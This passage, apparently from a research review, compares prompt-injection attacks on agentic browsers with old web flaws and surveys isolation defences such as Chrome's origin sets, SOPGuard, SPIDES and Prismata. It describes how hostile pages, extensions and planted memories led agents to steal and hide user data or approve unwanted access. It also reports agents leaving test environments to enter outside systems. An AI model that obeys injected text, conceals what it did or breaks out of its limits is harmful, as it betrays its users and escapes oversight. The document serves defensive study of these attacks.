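The demonstrations and surveys above don't document a theft from a real user. Google suggests that attackers may have held back because prompt injection used to seem exotic and difficult, and because hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably. Google expects more and better attacks because agents have become more valuable targets and attackers can use their own agents to cut the cost.

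Some thefts may also have gone unnoticed. In one of LayerX's ClaudeBleed tests, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outsider and then deleted the sent message, which would have left a real victim with little sign of the theft.

### Agents that left their test environments

Other incidents in 2026 affected real organisations without a human attacker. In *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, Cross (2026) counts five cases in July and August, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in which agents left test environments and got into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. In a separate study, the UK's AI Security Institute saw agents take unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

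Test escapes differ from EchoLeak and ClaudeBleed, in which an outsider turned the agent against its user. In a test escape, the agent pursues the task its developers gave it but exceeds the limits they intended. Cross blurs this distinction by listing prompt injection among the main causes of the year's incidents. *Anthropic reveals Claude AI model hacked three companies during tests* (Fadilpašić, 2026) instead attributes those hacks to a simple configuration error.

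An agent can escape a test environment without encountering any hostile content, so even perfect separation between web content and logins would not prevent it. Strict limits on which networks and tools an agent can reach would help against both test escapes and attacks through hostile content. A forecast of agent isolation should still leave test escapes out of its incident count, because including them would mix failures to contain the agent with failures to protect it from attackers.

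### Which agents researchers choose to attack

Comet appears in eight of the findings above, Claude's extension in six, and ChatGPT Atlas in two. These counts are poor evidence that Atlas is safer, because they also depend on how much scrutiny each product gets. Anyone can download Claude's extension and read its code, as The Hacker News did, but much of Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, where outsiders can't inspect it. Comet was also an early and ambitious product. Claude's extension had passed seven million downloads by the spring of 2026, according to aicentral, so a flaw in it is more newsworthy than one in Sigma.

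Payment probably also influences which products researchers study. For the BragJack findings, Google and Perplexity each paid $7,000, Microsoft paid $5,000, Opera $900 and Anthropic $600. A researcher who works for bounties has little reason to spend weeks on a product whose maker pays badly or doesn't answer.

Most of those who found these flaws also sell protection or compete with the product they tested. Brave makes a rival browser, and LayerX is joining the security company Akamai, according to Techstrong TV's *Inside BioShocking*. Michael Bargury, the co-founder of Zenity, told Forkast that agentic browsers dismantle the boundary that keeps any random website away from a user's bank account. He is right about how they work, but his company also benefits when customers worry about it. Several vendors confirmed the demonstrations by issuing fixes, but commercial interest still encourages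 researchers to publish dramatic successes and leave out attacks that failed. Those unpublished failures are part of the reason aicentral can write that researchers have broken every browser agent tested so far.

The list therefore overstates how often attacks succeed and misses some kinds of vulnerable agent. It includes hardly any of companies' internal agents, which may hold more authority than any consumer's browser.

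### Matching the incidents to browser flaws

Iqbal argues that agents undo three of the web's protections. They mix content from different origins in one text, which defeats the isolation between those origins. They can follow instructions written in plain text, which pass through the filters that websites use to remove scripts. They also click and type on their own, although many browser safeguards rely on a person watching. The first two explain why so many incidents resemble cross-site scripting, and the third helps explain the forged clicks.

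In the other large group, an agent accepts an order without checking who sent it. These cases resemble request forgery, or web pages that act on a message without checking its origin. No incident closely matches history sniffing or DNS rebinding. BragJack exposed browsing history in Comet, but the researchers read it directly rather than inferring it from the colour of a link.

Matching an incident to a row of the browser record means judging which boundary failed, and some incidents could fit two rows. A few fit none, mainly because the agent was deceived as a person might be, or because the problem was in the model or its task.

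| Incident | What crossed the boundary | Closest browser flaw |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | An outsider's email reached company files | Cross-site scripting |
| Brave's test of Comet, August 2025 | A Reddit comment reached the user's mail | Cross-site scripting |
| LayerX's link attack on Comet, October 2025 | A link reached connected services | Cross-site request forgery |
| Comet's internal interface, November 2025 | The browser reached the user's computer | Plug-ins with rules of their own |
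| HashJack | A link to an honest site reached the assistant | Client-side cross-site scripting |
| Gemini and Google Calendar, January 2026 | An invitation reached private meetings | Cross-site scripting |
| Koi's finding in Claude's extension, 2026 | Any website could instruct the agent | Cross-site request forgery |
| ClaudeBleed, April 2026 | Another extension could instruct the agent | Messages accepted from unchecked senders |
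| Forged clicks, July 2026 | Another extension could start fixed tasks | Cross-site request forgery, with some likeness to clickjacking |
| Planted memories, July 2026 | An email influenced later sessions | Cross-site scripting that a site stores |
| Attacks shown at Black Hat, August 2026 | Mail, invitations and links reached the agent | Cross-site scripting |
| BragJack, September 2026 | Another extension spoke as the agent's maker | Over-powerful browser extensions |
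| "Summarize with AI" buttons | A company's text entered the user's assistant | Cross-site request forgery, with a lasting effect |
| Injections by site operators | A site's own text could direct a visiting agent | Scripts reading pages from other servers, if the agent then opens another account |
| BioShocking, June 2026 | A game persuaded the agent to hand over credentials | None; closest to a confidence trick |
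| Comet and the fake shop | The agent trusted a false shop with a real card | None; closest to phishing |
| Poisoned model, July 2026 | A supplier's tampering entered the model | None; closest to a compromised software supplier |
| Changing connectors, July 2026 | Tools gained powers after review | None; closest to trusting another company's scripts |
| Test escapes, July and August 2026 | Agents exceeded the limits of their tests | None |

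## Tests of agentic browsers and of isolation designs for them

Researchers have to run the same tests on several products to find out how common a weakness is, because an incident report shows only how one product failed on one occasion. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) did this with seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026 for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. Other teams have designed systems to restore a boundary between the pages an agent reads and the accounts it can use, and most have published measurements.

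### Seven products and the same-origin policy

Roesner and Kohlbrenner put test pages on two domains, and some of the pages included a frame from the other domain. They asked each agent to summarise pages, answer questions about them and fill in text boxes, then noted what it read, did and remembered. They often couldn't tell whether an agent lacked an ability or its model had declined to use it.

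| Product | Read frames from other origins | Read tabs from other origins | Typed into a page when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
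| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs it to read something from another origin and then put it where the attacker can collect it. Atlas, Gemini, Claude and Comet could all do both. Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed the theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode, where a page obtained the content of a frame from another origin, and a frame obtained the content of the page around it.

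The second direction is more worrying, because the frame could be an advertisement on a page that shows private data. By contrast, a hostile page that frames a bank usually gets only a logged-out screen because of Chrome's 2020 change to cookies.

The researchers found the preconditions for theft in Gemini, Claude and Comet but no working injection, though they didn't try to develop a sophisticated one. In a simple test, the user told each agent to do whatever the page instructed. Atlas complied. The models in the other three refused, and only those refusals prevented the theft. The same-origin policy in these products therefore held only as long as the agent resisted prompt injection.

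Two products, Claude and Atlas in Agent Mode, could also read passwords that the screen showed only as dots. Claude could run its own scripts in any page or frame as well, because it is an extension with access to every site.

Edge, Brave and Firefox were more restricted, and they are safer mostly for that reason. In Firefox, the user presses a button and the browser writes a visible prompt that contains the page's text but doesn't mention that the page has frames. Copilot in Edge also seemed to have no information about frames, yet it was the only agent that freely read open tabs from other origins. None of the three would type into a page. If that limit is part of their design, a hostile page could mislead the user through them but couldn't make them act on a site.

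Some information passed between sites without any attack because Atlas, Gemini and Comet drew on earlier conversations. Near the end of the experiments, Comet correctly listed seven animals that a fictional Alice had said she liked on various test pages. False information could pass between sites in the same way. For example, an agent might recognise a fake bank site when the user visits it, but later give the user that site's phone number as the bank's.

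Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers call thoughtful responses. Anthropic, Mozilla and Perplexity had not replied when the paper was written. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection, although the researchers describe their attack on Atlas as a full proof of concept. The two sides may disagree about how much the attack depended on the user's own prompt. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that people avoid agentic browsers for now.

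### The Trail of Bits audit

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a January 2026 report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes successful attacks on several products. The company doesn't name the products because their makers declined coordinated disclosure, so outsiders can't check whether any are among the seven above.

The auditors divided an agentic browser into four trust zones:

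- the conversation, including the agent's history and local state
- the outside servers that run the model
- the websites the user visits, each a separate zone with its own private data
- the rest of the internet, including attackers' pages and files

Each of the agent's tools moves data between these zones. A tool that loads a page can bring hostile text into the conversation, and one that opens the user's mail can bring in private data. Any tool that makes a web request can carry data out. The auditors found that makers had given agents all three kinds of tool with few controls on how the tools worked together.

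Trail of Bits compares the resulting flaws to cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. To the auditors, a hostile document that changes what the agent tells the user is like a script injected through a link, and a stranger's social network message that takes effect each time the agent reads it is like a script stored on the site. They compare the theft of data from another site to request forgery because the agent's requests automatically carry the user's cookies.

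One of the auditors' short-term remedies is to run the agent's browsing without the user's cookies or history. This removes most of the danger, but it also removes the agent's access to the user's accounts, and that access is much of the reason to use an agent. Another is to show the user everything the agent is about to read, though the auditors admit that few people would check a long document.

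They also found that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security patches. An attacker might therefore exploit a known Chromium flaw without manipulating the agent.

### Filters and warnings

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes most defences in use as probabilistic and cites work by Nasr and colleagues showing that attackers who adapt to such defences repeatedly get past them.

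Filters that look for hostile pages also raise false alarms. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on five kinds of site, with 100 contaminated pages and 100 clean ones for each kind. None of the five had both a low miss rate and a low false alarm rate. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the contaminated pages but flagged between 6% and 44% of the clean ones. On three kinds of site, DataSentinel raised no false alarms but missed at least 98% of the contaminated pages.

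False alarms matter more because injections are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found them on roughly eight pages in a million. Even at its lowest false alarm rate, WebSentinel would raise about 60,000 false alarms and eight correct ones per million pages. The true number of injections is higher, but it would have to be thousands of times higher for most alarms to be correct.

The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes obey a hostile page, and to limit what happens next.

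### Chrome's origin sets

Google published the most detailed plan of any large browser maker on 8 December 2025. In Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, the company's engineers argue that a hijacked agent with access to every site would in effect bypass site isolation. Their design works as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the page content it may see, and proposes an action.
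2. If the action involves a new origin, a gate decides whether that origin is relevant to the task. The gate never sees untrusted page content.
3. Chrome keeps two sets of origins for the session. The agent can read pages from one set, and can read, click and type on pages from the other. If a frame's origin is in neither set, Chrome doesn't send its content to the model.
4. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares the proposed action with the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, and it can only approve or reject.
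5. Before the agent opens a banking or medical site on Google's list, or uses a saved password, Chrome asks the user. The agent also tries to stop before purchases, payments and messages.

Chrome also blocks URLs that the model generates itself unless they are known public ones, because a URL can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

Google first shipped a simpler version with only the set of origins where the agent could both read and act. The agent could therefore send data to any site it could read. Parker explains that Google wanted to see how the limits affected users' tasks before tuning them.

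By the definitions used here, the design is partly structural, because Chrome's code enforces the sets, and partly probabilistic, because a model decides what goes into them. A hostile page can't send input to the gate directly, but it can influence the planner, which proposes the origins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also note that it is unclear how the gate judges relevance, or how well that judgement would withstand malicious input.

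Gemini still read frames from other origins when they tested it several weeks after Google's announcement. This may be consistent with the design, since a request to summarise a whole page arguably makes its frames relevant. Parker gives no figures for attack success rates, lost tasks or delay.

The sets also depend on how the browser attributes content to its source, and that method is too simple for modern pages. When an advertising company's script writes text directly into a news page, the browser treats the text as the newspaper's own. Iqbal examined 1,270 real pages and found that browsers misattribute 58.7% of third-party elements this way. Chrome can hide an unrelated frame from the agent, but it would still show the agent this text.

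### Counting and tracking origins

Trail of Bits proposes a simpler rule that needs no model to judge relevance. The browser lists every origin whose content has entered the conversation. While the list is empty, the agent can make any request. With one origin on the list, it can make requests only to that origin, and with two or more it can make none, because nobody can tell which origin influenced its output. Each file counts as a separate origin. A web search counts as several, so the agent can search only at the start.

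The rule would have stopped most thefts between sites in the incidents above, but it would not stop theft within one site, because an agent that has read a hostile message on a social network could still send a reply there. It would also block any task that needs two sites.

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into the open-source browser BrowserOS, lets such tasks continue with the user's consent. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the text with the page's origin. When the agent derives something new, such as a summary or an average, SOPGuard identifies the texts it came from and gives it their labels. Before the agent writes text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If they differ, it blocks the action until the user approves.

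The team built ten kinds of page with private data, including bank and pharmacy pages, and five kinds where an attacker could plant text and collect the result. They ran BrowserOS 100 times on each pairing, with three models. Handwritten injections moved data between origins in 3% to 100% of runs, depending on the pairing and model. With SOPGuard, data never crossed without the user's approval. The team also tested Comet and Atlas, which had no such protection. Both leaked data in most pairings, but three runs per pairing are too few to estimate the rates precisely.

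In one setting, BrowserOS leaked data every time, even with no attacker. The user asked it to summarise a page and write the summary into a text box on that page, and the summary included the private contents of a frame. An injection detector could not have prevented the leak because there was no injection. When the private and public pages were separate and neither contained hostile text, the team saw no leaks.

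SOPGuard added 2.07% to 5.79% to running time and caused no measurable loss in completed tasks. Its weakest part is how it tracks derived text, because it relies on the same model that reads hostile pages. Two of the three models predicted labels that nearly always matched the labels people assigned. But these tests measured accuracy on ordinary prompts, and a hijacked model might attribute text to the wrong sources.

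### Checking requests to websites

Clicks are difficult to control because the same click tool can open a message or delete an account, depending on the page. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks the network request that the click produces. A request to a shop's order address means somebody is placing an order, whichever button started it.

The system needs each site to provide a list of its important requests and what they do, along with ready-made rules such as "allow purchases up to a chosen amount". A model that sees only the user's request and these rules picks the fewest rules the task needs. The user confirms them, and a browser extension then blocks everything else. In tests, three models chose the right rules at least 94% of the time for each kind of task. Most mistakes were small; one model confused a wish list with a shopping cart.

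Meng and colleagues found existing attacks too weak to test their system. When they reran WASP, a common set of attacks on web agents, fewer than 17% succeeded against one model and fewer than 7% against the others. So they wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on the code-hosting site GitLab, trying to delete projects or create access keys, for example. Their system blocked all 12. It added 7.25% to 15% to page navigation time, which is small compared with the time the model takes to respond.

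All 12 attacks required actions that the user's task didn't allow. If the task had been to post comments, a hijacked agent could have put stolen data in a comment, because the system doesn't track where the contents of a request came from. The paper doesn't measure how many ordinary tasks the restrictions would block.

Another problem is that somebody has to write and maintain a map for every site. Meng and colleagues expect site owners to do this because they already write script policies, but few owners write those policies well, as the counts from 2016 and 2025 showed. Where a site's map is incomplete, the user has only the protection the agent had before.

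### Hiding and disabling parts of a page

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) is a defence designed to need no work from site owners. It sits between the browser and the agent, and limits what the agent reads and which buttons it can use.

For each button, link and form field, a model decides whether the task requires it. The model is given only the task, the element's label and the sections of the page that contain it, so a hostile review elsewhere on the page can't influence its decision about the password settings. Prismata also works through the page from the outside in, and never gives anything inside a section more trust than the section itself. When it finds a sign such as a "Reviews" heading, it treats everything underneath as visitors' content without reading further. It then removes that content or, if the task needs it, lets the agent read but not click it.

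The method fails if hostile text lies among the sections that contain a button and has no heading or similar sign before it. Villa and Tan found this in about 0.1% of the paths they examined in a sample of more than 1,500 popular sites.

Prismata cut the average success rate of three kinds of attack from 85.5% to 0.7%. Without attacks, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks, down from 29.9%, or about a ninth fewer. The agent failed most tasks even without Prismata, so the loss could be quite different for a more capable one. The added time is a bigger drawback. In matched runs of 20 tasks, model requests took about two and a half times as long in total with Prismata, and they cost 47% more even with heavy reuse of earlier results.

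*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also hides content posted by visitors, but relies on labels from the site's owner or a model. Iqbal reports that a single mislabelled element raised the success rate of attacks on this system from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% rate against a defence based on prompting.

Iqbal's own system, INTACT, is designed to depend less on labels. It shows the model one element of the page at a time, so the model doesn't see the text of an advertisement when it makes a decision about the checkout button. The software around the model then allows only actions that the element supports, and asks the user before acting on third-party content. On 1,091 real pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary planner. The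 attacks that got past INTACT's planner could at most produce a request for the user's consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

### Separating the planner from the reader

Several designs borrow from CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind. It uses two models, because a model that has read hostile text can no longer be trusted to decide what actions to take. One model plans the whole task from the user's request without seeing any outside content. The second model reads that content but can't use tools. The planner refers to the second model's findings by name and passes them along without seeing what they contain.

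CaMeL suits agents whose tools have clear purposes, such as "send this message to this person". Villa and Tan argue that it can't be applied directly to web pages, where the planner has only general tools such as "click element 101" and can't choose the element until the page has been read. CaMeL's results with well-defined tools are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in a browser.

SPIDES, by Zverev and colleagues, adapts the idea to browsers:

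1. The user lists the sites she trusts, which must include every site where she has an account. The operators of these sites label each part of their pages to show whether they vouch for it and who may see it. SPIDES treats everything from other sites as public and untrusted.
2. Before the model sees a page, SPIDES replaces untrusted or confidential parts with numbered placeholders. On a shop's page, the model would see the price but not the reviews or the saved card number.
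3. The model can send a placeholder to a second model, which can read the text but has no tools, and receive the answer as another placeholder. It can also reveal the text, but SPIDES then treats the whole conversation as influenced by it.
4. On a trusted site, the agent can click or submit a form without approval only if no untrusted text has influenced the action. On other sites, and when it only fills in a form, it may also proceed if the site is allowed to see all the data involved.

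Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites, with 56 attacks and 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required moving data between origins. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker could choose a model's output whenever the model read the attacker's text. SPIDES still blocked every attack. Between 4.6% and 6.8% of the attacks succeeded against the masking system of Nikolić and colleagues, and between 53.2% and 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard.

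The comparison is a harsh test of SOPGuard, which was designed to control the flow of data between origins, not to prevent every misuse of an account. But it shows how much damage an attacker can do within a single origin. The attacker can make an agent post the user's account details in a public comment on the same site, or buy something the user doesn't want.

Agents using SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. Two of the five models completed more tasks with SPIDES than with no defence. For one of them, this was partly because SPIDES hid sensitive attachments, which avoided refusals by the model provider's safety filters. SPIDES triggered 1.84 approval requests per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard.

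SPIDES's result of zero depends on operators labelling content correctly. If an operator marks visitors' reviews as trusted, any reviewer can attack the agent through a review. Operators must also do far more for SPIDES than for earlier optional defences such as Trusted Types, which almost no popular sites had adopted by June 2026.

The following figures come from different attacks, sites and models, so they don't rank the systems:

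| System | Where it intervenes | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Effect on ordinary tasks | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard | When the agent writes text into a page | 3% to 100% | 0% without the user's approval | No measurable loss | 2.07% to 5.79% more time |
| ceLLMate | Requests leaving the browser | 12 scripts that carried out attacks directly | 0 of 12 | Not measured | 7.25% to 15% more navigation time |
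| Prismata | Page content and buttons | 85.5% | 0.7% | 29.9% completed before, 26.6% after | About 2.5 times the model request time |
| INTACT | One page element at a time | 73.1% | 12.8%, at most as consent requests | Disrupted 3.7% | Extra time, which parallel requests could reduce |
| SPIDES | Every click, entry and page change | 53.2% to 73.2% with SOPGuard | 0% | 67.1% to 86.1% completed | 1.84 approvals per completed task |

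### A recipe on one site and a cart on another

Suppose a user asks her agent to add the ingredients from a recipe site to her cart at an online grocer. She is logged in to the grocer, which has her address and card details. Parker uses almost the same task to explain why agents must work across sites.

To shop for a recipe, an agent has to carry the ingredient list from the recipe site to the grocer. It must not carry the user's address back to the recipe site, and nothing on that site should be able to place an order. A same-origin policy for agents that banned all movement of data between origins would prevent the theft of the address, but it would also prevent the agent from doing the shopping.

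The table applies each system's published rules to the task. It assumes that a hostile stranger wrote part of the recipe page.

| System | Can the agent fill the cart? | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, full design | Yes, if the gate accepts both sites | The recipe could add unwanted goods |
| Chrome, as first shipped | Yes | As above, and her address could go to the recipe site if the critic missed it |
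| Trail of Bits' rule | No, not after reading the recipe | The agent could still post private data within one site |
| SOPGuard | Yes, after she approves the transfer | Clicks that write no text, such as an order button, get no check |
| ceLLMate | Yes, if she names both sites and they have maps | The recipe could add unwanted goods, since cart changes are allowed |
| Prismata | Yes, with the recipe as read-only text | The recipe could change the choice of goods |
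| CaMeL | Only if both sites offer suitable tools | The recipe could supply false ingredients |
| SPIDES | Yes, with her approval if the recipe is untrusted | She could approve a bad list, or an operator could mislabel the text |

The direction in which data can move matters more than the number of sites involved. In Chrome's full design, the agent can read the recipe site but not write to it, so it can copy the ingredients from the site but can't send her address there. The version Google shipped first lacks this protection because it uses a single set of sites for both reading and writing. Trail of Bits' rule also ignores direction, which makes it easy to enforce but prevents the agent from doing the task.

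When an agent shops for the ingredients in a recipe, several systems would let a malicious recipe add ten jars of saffron to the cart. They restrict which actions the agent can take, but the agent still has to use the recipe's text to decide what to buy. A person shopping from the same recipe could make the same mistake, though they would be more likely to notice it. Requiring confirmation before payment limits the harm if the user reads the order.

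SPIDES has the strictest limits on the influence of untrusted text, but if no such text has influenced the agent, it lets the agent send confidential data even to a site that isn't authorised to see it. Zverev and colleagues allow this because the user may have asked for the transfer. An agent that misunderstood the user could therefore leak data without an attacker, which is the kind of leak that SOPGuard catches.

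### Agents that approve access requests

Sometimes the agent can give an attacker lasting access, so the attacker doesn't need to take anything through the agent. Many websites let a user grant another company's program access to her account by clicking "approve", which is supposed to show that she agrees.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes tests in which agents read a page where an outsider had planted a short note. In all 73 attack runs, across two models, the agents either approved access that the user's task hadn't mentioned or registered an address that wasn't in the task to receive the account's future billing events. They did neither in 92 runs with a harmless note. The test server didn't require a login or second confirmation, so services with stronger checks might stop some of these attacks.

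Telling the model that only the user's task could authorise access helped little, and 7 of 10 attacks on one model still succeeded. Hossen then moved the check to the service that grants access. Before the agent started, the service received a list of the approvals the task allowed. The agents still sent the unwanted request in all 70 attack runs, and the service rejected every one. It accepted the request in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

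The result was perfect even though the agent was completely fooled, which is good evidence for putting the check outside the model. The remaining problem is producing the list. Hossen fixed it in advance for each test, but in practice software would have to derive it from what the user typed, and each service would have to accept it.

### When the page engine is compromised

All the systems above assume that the browser works properly. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, presented at a 2026 security conference, drops this assumption and examines what happens when an attacker exploits a memory flaw and takes over the process that displays the attacker's own page.

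Site isolation limits the damage a compromised page process can do in an ordinary browser, because other sites' pages, such as a bank's, run in separate processes. An agentic browser also has a privileged process that takes the user's instructions, runs the agent and exchanges messages with the page processes. Lee and colleagues tested two open-source agentic browsers and seven browser extensions. In all nine, a compromised page process could give the agent orders or read private data stored for the agent's use. The agent could then act on any site, including ones whose pages the attacker couldn't reach directly.

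The researchers found two causes. The privileged process didn't check that instructions came from the user, and page processes could read the agent's storage without restriction. Both are ordinary programming faults with known remedies. Browser makers can verify where each instruction comes from, limit access to storage, send page processes less information and protect the user's prompt from changes.

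This attack requires more skill than planting text in a comment, but it is plausible. From January 2023 to December 2025, researchers disclosed an average of at least one Chrome flaw every two months that allowed such a takeover. Browsers that fall weeks or months behind on patches remain exposed after the fix is public. Lee and colleagues chose open-source browsers so that they could inspect the code, so their results don't show whether Atlas or Comet has the same faults.

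### What benchmarks can't show about attackers

A real attacker can study a defence and keep trying, but a benchmark usually contains attacks written before the defence existed. WASP has only 21 attacker goals on two websites, and recent models resist most of its attacks without any added defence. A new defence tested only on WASP could therefore score very well while adding very little protection.

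Zverev et al. and Meng et al. avoided this problem by assuming that the attacker already controlled the model. Their tests show whether the limits hold under that assumption, which is the right thing to test for a structural defence. They don't show how often attackers would gain control, so nobody can use the results to estimate how many thefts to expect.

The test sites are also simpler than real ones. Most teams built their own pages or used copies without live advertisements and outside scripts, which are a major source of untrusted text. Iqbal used real pages for this reason, but considered only attacks on a single page, and the recipe task would need at least two pages.

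These tests also don't account for users' mistakes. Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal person who always recognises an unsafe request. SOPGuard's 0% likewise depends on the user refusing. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite older studies in which people often missed browser warnings and paid less attention as prompts became more frequent. SOPGuard would give hardly any protection to a user who approves every request, but its benchmark result would still be 0%.

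A low success rate can also understate the risk because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt against Prismata had an independent 0.7% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, though. Most pages might offer no opening, but an attacker who found a working opening could use it on every visitor's agent.

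## Where the comparison between browsers and agents holds and fails

Tests can show how agents behave under attack today, but not how long their makers will take to protect them. The browser record can help with that question only if agents resemble browsers in the ways that made browser defences fast or slow. The case for using it has five premises:

1. Agents and browsers fail because trusted instructions and hostile content share a channel.
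2. In both, an outsider tricks a program into misusing authority that it holds for someone else.
3. Enforcing limits from outside the exposed component worked for browsers and should work for agents.
4. Browser makers were slow because billions of existing pages had to keep working, and agent makers will be slow for similar reasons.
5. Attackers and defenders will keep working at roughly the speed of the past 30 years.

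### Instructions and content in one channel

In both cross-site scripting and prompt injection, a program receives a stranger's text mixed with trusted text and acts on instructions in the stranger's text. This pattern is older than the web. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) groups prompt injection with two older flaws. In a buffer overflow, data written past the memory set aside for it changes what the program does next. In SQL injection, text a visitor types into a web form becomes part of a command to the site's database.

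On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues that comparing the two attacks gives developers false hope because SQL injection has an exact fix. The developer sets the structure of the database command first, and the database then treats whatever the visitor typed as a value. This works because a database has a strict rule for what counts as a command.

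A language model has no such rule. It predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text before it, whoever wrote that text. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, or mark which parts of the input are data, but David C describes this as overlaying a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Developers should therefore limit what a model can do when an injection succeeds, and a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

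OpenAI has conceded much the same about its own browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two weeks later, compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The admission is more credible because OpenAI had a commercial reason to sound more confident.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves mathematically that prompt injection can't be perfectly prevented in a model that represents trusted and untrusted text in the same way, with no enforced separation between them. Such a model can't reliably identify where a piece of text came from, and untrusted text enters the calculations that determine the model's behaviour. Training can't fix this, because it covers a finite number of examples and an attacker can reword a command endlessly.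 The proof doesn't cover models with a different design, or limits imposed outside the model.

All this is a strong objection to expecting a cure inside the model, but a weaker one to the comparison with browsers, which never solved injection as cleanly as databases did. A browser has an exact rule for what counts as a script, yet cross-site scripting has remained a problem for at least 26 years because the rule doesn't identify who wrote the script. Site isolation succeeded without a perfect page engine because its designers assumed that an attacker might take the engine over. People designing structural defences for agents can assume the same about the model.

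Agent makers lack an easy remedy that web developers have. A framework such as React can display a visitor's script as harmless text, but nobody has an equivalent for a sentence that a model has to read.

### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy", which Sitaker applied to request forgery in 2000 and LayerX applied to Claude's extension in 2026, comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from about 1977, set at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

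Tymshare's customers used a compiler that could write its debugging output to a file they named. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own system folder, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write there. The same folder held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

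Hardy couldn't trace the failure to a faulty line of code. The compiler had some authority from each of two parties and no way to specify which authority it was using. Making it check file names would not have helped, because customers had good reasons to name files in other folders, and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one. The engineers then let programs declare whose authority they were using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. The rule for opening a file eventually contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

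His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for that file, and so could not give one to the compiler.

Request forgery closely fits this story, with the browser in place of the compiler. Several agent incidents also fit, including extensions giving Claude instructions through a channel it trusted.

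Prompt injection fits the confused deputy problem less well. A compiler with two capabilities would always use the one the customer supplied to write its debugging output, because its code makes it do so. An agent with access to a shop and a bank may use the wrong one after reading a hostile page, even if each permission is clear. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that, unlike Hardy's compiler, they can't be fixed.

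The response is to give the agent fewer privileges to misuse. David C cites a suggestion from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could. The rule is restrictive, since a user may well want her agent to act on an email, but it doesn't require the model to recognise an attack.

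### Limits from outside the model

In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities argue that developers should treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats a program, and check its actions before they take effect. They base this on decades of experience with other software, including browsers.

In 2026, Mozilla set AI models with access to Firefox's source code to look for ways out of the restricted processes that display web pages. Researchers had earlier escaped by tampering with certain built-in objects in the privileged main process, and Mozilla had responded by locking those objects by default instead of fixing each escape separately. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the models tried this route many times and that this structural defence stopped them.

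Browser makers could write a simple rule that compares sites' addresses because one site seldom needs to read another, but people use agents largely to carry information between sites. Wang and colleagues separate acceptable transfers from unacceptable ones by whether the user authorised them, as she does when she copies text between tabs herself. When an agent does the copying, comparing the two addresses can't show whether she wanted it.

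A blanket ban on transfers would fail here, as it would in the recipe task. To check a user in for a flight, for instance, an agent has to give the airline her date of birth (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*). Information flowing where it shouldn't is therefore the hardest failure to forbid outright, and it is also the most common, occurring in all 11 attacks on real products that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines.

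Phones and web pages avoid part of this difficulty because someone knows in advance what the software is for. An Android app's developer chooses from a fixed set of permissions, and a website's owner decides which scripts its pages load. But an agent receives its task in natural language, and may have to follow instructions it finds while working, such as the manual for a tool.

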